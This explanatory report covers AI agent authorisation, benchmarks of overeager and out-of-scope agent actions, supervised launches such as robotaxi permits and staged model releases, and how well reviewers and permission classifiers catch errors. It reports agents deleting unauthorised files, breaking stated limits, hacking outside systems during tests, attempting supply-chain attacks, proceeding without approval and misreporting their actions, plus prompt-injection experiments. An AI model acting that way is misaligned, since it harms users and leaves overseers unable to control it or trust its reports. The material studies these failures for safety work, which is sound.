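For each request, let C be 1 if the request falls outside the task's authority and 0 otherwise. Let E be 1 if the service executes it and 0 otherwise. Harmful execution is then

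H = C × E.

A credential can change E, and therefore H, but it can't change a C that the model has already determined.

Five small models made 6,374 valid requests after reading the planted text, and 2,054 of these were outside the task's authority. With a broad credential, which didn't limit actions or resources, the service executed 1,649 of them. These harmful executions made up 8.9% to 37.8% of valid requests, depending on the model. The other 405 unauthorised requests failed for unrelated reasons, so they aren't evidence that restricting the credential works. Three credentials restricted to the task's actions and resources allowed no harmful executions, and the service never refused a permitted request.

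Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero unauthorised actions. The harder problem is deciding what the limit should be, which he did by hand for every scenario. He also didn't measure whether the models finished their tasks correctly. In an earlier trial, a restricted credential let a legitimate payment through twice, because it listed the permitted actions but not how often the agent could take them. The payment system needs its record of earlier refunds for the same reason.

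Software can try to derive the limits on an agent's actions from the user's words. Hagverdiyev describes one such system, PAuth, which authorised all 100 tasks in a precisely worded set without interrupting the user, but only 71 of 100 with the original wording. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks a system prevents.

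### Overeager actions on harmless tasks

An agent can also take an overeager action, one that goes beyond what the user authorised even though the task is harmless and no attacker is involved. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in his review addressed such actions.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built a benchmark for agents that write and run code. They count an action as overeager if it meets both of these conditions:

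- It is outside the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly.
- It changes something, such as a file or a running program, or reads from a place on a list of sensitive ones, such as stored keys.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one holds the only copy of the passwords for a live database. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. That run would have passed a test of task completion, because the junk was gone.

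Each scenario contains traps, which are checks for particular out-of-scope actions. The researchers compared a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script to decide whether each scenario was informative. They kept a scenario only if each bolder script set off every trap that the more careful one did, and the overeager script set off at least one more than the cautious one. An agent also had to be able to finish the task without setting off any traps. The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and the researchers collected about 7,500 runs from four agent products and six models. They applied fixed rules to a log of each run to determine whether the agent had overstepped.

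The table gives the share of runs with an overeager action for the three models that the researchers tried in all four products.

| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. The other three products are more permissive and had rates from 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, about 75% compared with 70% to 74% for the others, but the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

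False alarms account for some of the difference. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules flagged 25, and human reviewers confirmed 19. All six false alarms involved one type of scenario. In a repeat of the benchmark, that type produced about 18% of the flags for Claude Code and none for OpenHands. Even without those flags, Claude Code's rate would have been several times higher than OpenHands's.

### Tests that spell out the scope

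Qu and colleagues also tested whether agents can look safer on a benchmark because its prompts state what is off limits. They ran Claude Code on 76 scenarios twice, changing only whether the prompt included a section stating the scope of the user's consent.

With GLM-4.6 as the model, none of the runs overstepped when the prompt stated the scope, but 13 of the 76, or 17.1%, did when it was absent. If the section made no difference, each of those 13 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance of all 13 going the same way would be

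2 × 0.5¹³ ≈ 0.00024,

or about 1 in 4,100. Removing the section also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

A test that lists the forbidden actions in the prompt measures how well an agent follows a list, and users rarely write one. In these scenarios, an agent overstepped in about one run in six without the list and in none with it, so a developer who tested only with the list would have missed the problem. Stating the limits in the system prompt is still worthwhile, but the test should use the system prompt that will be in place after release and requests worded as customers would word them.

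The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and a repeat run of MiniMax-M2.7 with no stated scope gave a rate of 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the 500 scenarios, which also vary the prompt style and the files in the folder, stating the limits lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Newer models and everyday work

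Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of work, including travel, finance and health care. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post through the user's account.

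The sandbox did not block the forbidden actions, so the test measured whether the agents would avoid them on their own. The researchers did 6,864 runs, testing every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks. Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100. It looked only for the actions listed in advance, so it may have missed other violations. But the tasks come from situations in which agents had already overstepped, and ordinary work may cause fewer failures.

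Agents took a forbidden action in 19.1% of completed runs, so completing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of forbidden actions, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs with a planted malicious instruction. Testing an assistant only against attackers would therefore miss many of its failures.

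Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of work, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, while a real person may approve one without reading it closely.

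These results also cast doubt on whether the advantage of OpenHands holds generally. It was one of the three frameworks tested here, and their overall rates ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7%. The much larger gap that Qu and colleagues found may be specific to coding tasks or to how they configured each product. A company can't assume that choosing a particular framework will keep its agent to authorised actions.

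### When the goal is out of bounds

In both of these benchmarks, an agent can finish its task without overstepping. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) instead has 30 tasks in which the agent can reach the goal only by breaking the stated limits, so the right decision is to stop without the answer. The tasks come from security testing, where a client gives permission to probe certain systems and doing anything else may be a crime.

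One task asks the agent to check whether an ordinary help-desk account can read a restricted ticket, without changing any ticket's owner or status. Eight models attempted each task three times with no limits, three times with casually worded limits and three times with formal ones, for a total of 2,160 runs.

In the 1,440 runs with limits, an agent could answer correctly only by breaking them, and 227 runs ended with a correct answer. An agent could also break the limits without finding the answer, or find it and not submit it, so a language model read the remaining runs and flagged another 331 as violations. In 46 of these, the answer had appeared in the output the agent received.

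| Model | Reached the goal with no limits | Stayed within stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

Trinity's high score for staying within limits may partly reflect its inability to get past them. Among the more capable models, ability didn't predict whether a model stayed within its limits. Opus 4.8 reached the goal more often than Sonnet 4.6 and was twice as likely to stay within the limits.

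An expert reviewed 100 of the judging model's verdicts and found that it had missed no violations, but 14 of the 50 runs it flagged contained none. Correcting for these false positives raises Opus 4.8's figure to 77.4% and Sonnet 4.6's to 38.1%. Caldwell and colleagues call the study a pilot and regard its violation rates as an upper limit for work that an agent can finish within scope. They found no consistent benefit from formal wording.

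A billing assistant will also often get requests it can't complete within its limits. If a customer wants a $70 refund and the limit is $50, the assistant should pass the request to a clerk. The company should include such requests in its tests and check that the assistant doesn't send two refunds of $35 instead. The payment system should also apply the $50 limit to the total refunded on each disputed charge, so that splitting a refund doesn't get around it.

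### Training for restraint

Developers can also train a model to use less authority. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) defined the access sufficient for each of 1,500 tasks and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to avoid using more. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The researchers selected the training run that produced these figures. They intend the training to complement external limits, which are still necessary because some errors persist.

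### The industry record in 2026

In July 2026, agents undergoing cybersecurity tests tried to compromise real outside systems and sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran some of the tests, described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can stop out-of-scope actions as they happen, and redesigning its tests so that containment doesn't depend on the model staying within scope. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these changes and the work that remains. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which took a week to learn of one of the incidents, also isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring.

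OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in outside evaluations described in OpenAI's system card, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval.

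Both findings can be correct, because a model may behave better on ordinary coding work and worse in a simulated attack. A deployer therefore needs results from tasks like its own. It should also set the tool to require approval before acting, instead of relying on the model to wait.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

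Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the underlying model for later versions, and use further training to reward the correct behaviour.

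## Launching with people supervising the model

A billing assistant can follow every rule in the payment system and still refund a late fee that the customer owed. Someone has to compare the decision with the facts to notice the mistake. In a supervised launch, people make this comparison for some or all of the model's first real cases, and the deployer reduces the supervision as evidence accumulates.

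### Forms of supervision

The table lists five arrangements, from the one that trusts the model least to the one that trusts it most.

| Form | How it works | What it reveals | Cost | Harm it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The model answers real cases, but nobody acts on the answers | Errors on live inputs, and technical faults | Someone must establish the right answers, and the model helps nobody yet | Harm from how people later respond to the outputs |
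| Approval of every output | A person accepts, edits or rejects each output before it takes effect | What staff correct, and how often | Staff time on every case | Errors that the reviewer accepts |
| Model as second reader | A person and the model judge each case separately, and another person settles disagreements | Cases on which they differ | One full human reading of every case | Errors that both make |
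| Supervision with power to intervene | The model acts while a person watches and can stop it | Situations in which people step in | Constant attention | Harm that happens faster than a person can react |
| Review of a sample afterwards | The model acts alone, and people check some cases later | How often common errors occur | A little staff time | Harm that has already happened, and rare errors outside the sample |

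Suppose the telephone company handles 10,000 conversations a day, each with one reply, and a clerk needs one minute to check a reply. Approving every reply takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 clerks on eight-hour shifts. Checking a random 5% afterwards takes one clerk a little over eight hours a day.

That clerk will see few of the rare mistakes. If one conversation in 5,000 contains a serious error, the assistant makes two such errors a day, and the sample has a 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% chance of including at least one. Over 30 days the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%, but by then the assistant has made about 60 serious errors. The company could improve on this by having the clerk read every conversation that ended in a refund and only a sample of the rest.

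Shadow mode suits a model that makes one judgement per case, such as the retinal model. It is less informative for a conversation. If the assistant's hidden reply asks for a bill number while the clerk's real reply offers a refund, the customer answers the clerk, and nobody learns how the assistant's conversation would have gone. The same problem arises with an agent whose first action would have changed what it saw next.

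When the model is the second reader, the benefit depends on whether the person and the model make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of tumours. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss the same tumour only 1% of the time. If the same tumours are hard for both, they could both miss up to 10%, and nobody else looks at those cases because the two readings agree.

Interventions can also be hard to interpret. When a safety driver brakes, nobody finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself. The developer can replay the moment in simulation, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. Few interventions may mean that the car drives well or that the driver has stopped watching, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

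### A silent trial at a children's hospital

Hospitals often call shadow mode a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development. The team then ran it on new patients as they arrived, without showing clinicians the predictions, and the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

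The researchers looked for the cause and found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The original test had not revealed the problem, and no child's treatment had depended on the faulty predictions.

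A silent trial can also correct a figure that looks good overall, as the one at Mass General Brigham did for Epic's sepsis model. But neither trial could show whether clinicians would respond sensibly to the predictions. A research team should decide beforehand what to do if the model flags a dangerous condition that the clinicians have missed, because keeping silent could harm the patient.

### Limiting the users and checking the outputs

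People often call any cautious launch a pilot, which can hide whether anybody is checking the model's work. If the telephone company offers its assistant to 1% of customers and lets it answer alone, the company has limited who may use the model, but nobody is supervising the model. To supervise the model without limiting its users, the company could offer the assistant to everyone and have a clerk approve each reply.

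Limiting the number of users reduces how many people an error can affect, but the company discovers the error only if someone reports it. Customers will probably complain about a missing refund, but not about one that is too generous.

A limit on users may also be meant to keep out people who would misuse the model. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, treats this purpose separately from learning about a model's effects. It recommends approved applications with checks on identity or eligibility to prevent misuse. To learn about effects, it recommends releasing the most advanced models in limited, experimental environments before considering full deployment. It calls step-by-step release an "emerging and less-explored guardrail", so the advice rests more on judgement than on measured results.

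### California's permits for robotaxis

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, have had the most formal supervised launches. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them.

California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

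The safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and must be able to take over immediately. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the company to give the DMV its mileage and records of collisions, sudden braking and system failures before removing that person. To change its operating limits, a company that already tests light vehicles without a driver needs at least 25,000 miles with a safety driver, spread throughout the operational design domain.

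The mileage alone is weak evidence about serious crashes. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a particular kind of crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the rate of one such crash per 16,700 miles. Fatal crashes are far rarer than that even among human drivers. This is one reason to require a safety case as well, as the DMV does. It must cover the testing process, cybersecurity and the company's response to incidents, among other subjects.

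A driverless car may still have human help. The DMV's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who can advise a stuck car or give it a new goal, from a remote driver, who can steer and brake. For a remote assistant, the safety case must include the average and maximum delay on the connection to the car. The person supervising from an office instead of the driver's seat depends on cameras and a network, and may act too late to prevent a collision.

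The CPUC issues four permits of its own, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has received all of them.

| CPUC permit | Safety driver on board | Fares allowed | When Waymo received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | Before February 2022 |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | February 2022 |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No | November 2022 |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | August 2023 |

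Waymo therefore charged for supervised rides before it could offer the public unsupervised ones, which were free at first. The Drivered Pilot is the most restrictive of the four permits, as it bans fares and requires a safety driver. The other three lift one or both of these restrictions, and companies don't all obtain them in the same order. The CPUC can also suspend permits, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists three suspended permits for Cruise, a former competitor.

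### Waymo after the safety driver

CPUC announced that the driverless pilot covered San Francisco and parts of several nearby cities, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved the first paid driverless service, which covered San Francisco at all hours. Waymo then gained approval for parts of Los Angeles in March 2024 and for San José in May 2025.

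Waymo's latest expansion, in August 2026, allows rides in 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). The DMV had approved the new areas and a new vehicle in November 2025. CPUC staff then asked how Waymo stops children from riding alone and how it protects riders during major disruptions, according to the agency's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Test drives with an adult employee in the driver's seat would reveal little about either problem.

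By then, Waymo's roughly 3,000 vehicles had made more than 20 million trips (Electrek, 2026). Even so, in November 2026 the DMV barred it from California's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while it investigates. Waymo paused freeway rides in all its US markets and filed two safety recalls, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*.

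The ban left the rest of the service running. Under the April rules, the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it drives, without withdrawing the permit. Waymo's cars had failed even after millions of successful trips, but because their approved context was described partly by type of road, the regulator could remove the type where they had failed.

### Tesla in Austin and the Bay Area

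Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Most of the first riders were influencers and selected customers, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Tesla therefore limited who could ride while also supervising the cars.

In January 2026 Tesla removed the human monitor from a small number of cars and kept one in the others. Observers saw other Teslas following the unsupervised cars, though BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed why. If the people in the following cars could stop a robotaxi, Tesla was still supervising it from outside.

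By August, Tesla seems to have stopped putting staff in its Austin cars. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reports that a volunteer-run tracker had recorded 170 rides in two weeks, all without a monitor. If those rides were a random sample, the share with a monitor would be below about 1.8%, but people who log their rides may not use the service at typical times and places.

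In September Tesla introduced the Cybercab in Austin, first at an event for invited guests and then for the public. It reached Dallas in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The car has no steering controls, so a monitor inside couldn't take over the steering, and Tesla cannot go back to an ordinary safety driver in that vehicle if problems appear.

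Tesla's mileage figures are difficult to use as evidence of safety. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. Supervisors may have prevented crashes during supervised miles, so adding those miles to unsupervised ones makes the record look stronger than it is.

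In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still have a person in the driver's seat. An official at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there. Tesla holds the type of permit that a limousine company needs. Waymo and other companies with autonomous vehicle permits must send the CPUC data on each trip, including any stop in which a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help. Electrek reports that Tesla doesn't have to send this data, so the public can't see how often its drivers step in.

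### Staged releases by AI laboratories

AI laboratories have mostly limited who can use a new model, or how much of it they can use, and have seldom had people check each output. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It first released only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

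OpenAI set this timetable itself and published what it had learned. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI also said it had so far found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had less effect than it might have, because two Brown University researchers released their own copy of the full-size model in August. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn one after finding a problem.

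When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and had developers apply for access. It also reviewed their products before launch. Reviewers could reject an unsuitable purpose, but they judged the plan for a product rather than each answer the model later gave. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. In 2022 it reported that misuse had been broader than the political disinformation it had feared, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Learning this from a restricted release was useful because OpenAI could stop the users involved and plan for such misuse in later models.

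Governments now sometimes limit who can use a model at launch. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company shared the participants' names with the government, while the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* says the administration approved them. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps new tools from other users, including people who defend computer systems.

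OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. Much of the checking was automatic, with classifiers examining the model's output on cybersecurity and biology as it appeared. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause the answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. Flagged activity could lead to a review of the whole account. Outside experts continued to attack the safeguards during the preview.

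Anthropic also restricted its models that month, but for a different reason. It took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after releasing them because a government order barred foreign nationals from using them. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic believed the government acted after learning that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later restored limited access to Mythos 5. A nationality rule isn't designed to find a model's errors, though it may keep some people from using the model.

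OpenAI chose the limits for GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September it began the rollout with a small set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. It reserved the full cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. These abilities therefore stay restricted for longer than the rest of the model, which makes sense if they are the main danger. But a few days with the first organisations is too short to learn much about rare failures.

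Nobody seems to have published what the restricted period revealed for any of these three releases in 2026. OpenAI promised more test results for GPT-5.6 at general release, but those are not a record of which legitimate requests the safeguards blocked, or which attacks succeeded, during the preview. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether a slower release was also safer.

### Whether a clean pilot predicts general release

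The first users of a new system are rarely typical. Nuro, another robotaxi developer, began its passenger trials with selected Uber employees, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Employees may avoid awkward journeys, know what the car can do, and forgive its mistakes. OpenAI did not name the early users of GPT-5.6 Sol or say what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders cannot judge how closely they resembled later users.

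The effect on a pilot's results can be large. Suppose 20% of the telephone company's customers would volunteer to try the assistant, and it makes errors in 1% of their conversations. With everyone else, who may write less clearly or have more complicated bills, it makes errors in 4%. A pilot with volunteers shows an error rate of 1%, but at general release the rate is

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 4% = 3.4%.

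The company can deal with this problem by choosing pilot customers at random, which makes the expected error rate 3.4%. It can also compare the pilot customers' complaints and wrong refunds with those of customers who still reach a clerk, because only chance decided who was in which group. The company should randomize by customer rather than by message, or a customer might switch between the assistant and a clerk in the middle of a dispute.

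However, a random group contains few unusual customers. If one customer in 200 shares an account with someone else, a pilot of 1,000 customers will include about five of them. Even if the assistant makes no mistakes with those five, its error rate for shared accounts could be as high as 45%. The company should therefore recruit more unusual customers on purpose, for example 200 with shared accounts. If the assistant made no mistakes with them, the upper bound on that error rate would fall to about 1.5%. When calculating the overall error rate, the company must weight those customers at their true share of one in 200.

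California's rules require companies to log test miles throughout the operational design domain, so they can't qualify by repeatedly driving one easy road. For heavy trucks, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 required miles with a safety driver may come from other states, but at least 100,000 must come from the intended domain in California.

Neither method works well for testing safeguards against misuse. OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 partners as trusted, and trusted partners are less likely than the general public to attack the safeguards, so the preview could provide good evidence about how often the safeguards obstruct honest work but little about how well they withstand criminals. Attacks by outside experts can partly fill this gap, although OpenAI concedes that no evaluation can represent every multi-step attack. A lottery among the general public would include a few attackers, but they would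 then have access to the model.

Some failures depend on how many copies of a system are running. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stopped cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Several hundred cars stopping in a power cut could delay buses and ambulances across a city, whereas ten would be a nuisance. A ten-car pilot would not reveal this problem, whichever riders the operator chose. The operator can simulate a mass stoppage, rehearse it with the emergency services, and add cars in steps small enough that its staff could still clear stopped cars from the road.

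## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Human review at launch reduces harm only if reviewers notice the model's mistakes. The share of errors they catch is called reviewer sensitivity, and a deployer can't work it out from how often they approve replies. If 3% of an assistant's replies are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of replies at random also approves 97%, but catches only about 3% of the errors.

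### Why a mostly correct model is hard to check

If the telephone company's clerks approve every reply, each checks about 480 per shift. If one reply in 5,000 contains a serious error, a clerk will encounter one about every ten shifts. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, saying that false negatives rise as prevalence falls. He was discussing breast screening, where he put the prevalence of disease at about 0.4%, twenty times the rate of serious errors in this example.

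Habit makes the problem worse. If several thousand replies in a row have been correct, a clerk who approves them without reading gets no warning that their attention has slipped. The clerk may also lack the time to check. To find out whether a customer owed a refunded late fee, the clerk has to open the account, which may take longer than the minute allowed for each reply.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It can affect even someone who is looking closely, because the suggestion changes what they look for. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review says the fluent, assured language of generative models might strengthen the bias, but it found no study that tested this directly.

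### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people use such prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

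The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
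|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, so a person reviewing commands after this classifier would help least with the ones that get past it.

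The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at about that rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one. The comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier, so we can't tell whether this was the case.

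The assistant makes two serious errors a day. If the telephone company's clerks caught 13.6% of them, they would stop roughly one every four days and spend a combined 167 hours a day checking.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in users or their work may explain part of the gap. Many users had also weakened the approval prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

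On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic had commissioned and reported the comparison in which auto mode did better. It had a commercial reason to want that result, since it says that business customers in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. A slanted design probably can't explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%. But the testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

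### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports worse figures. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

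The classifier works in two stages. The first, a fast filter, missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage reasons about each flagged action. It clears most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The danger is often clear from the command alone, but judging consent requires knowing what the user meant. Anthropic therefore called auto mode arguably a regression for somebody who reviews every action carefully. At that time, users approved 93% of prompts. The August experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so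 the 89% figure gives a deployer little evidence of how well the classifier judges consent.

### An experiment with everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on consent. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

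One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
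|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Approving each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than standing rules, after adjustment, and the difference remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Automated review blocked 14.5 points more than the rules, but that difference was not significant after the correction. Necessary actions were still completed at a high rate throughout.

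The rules did badly mainly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Even for private information, where "never" had no downside in this task, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts for kinds of action they had earlier said should never happen. They reported feeling strongly in control under all three arrangements, so those reports did not show how well they were protected.

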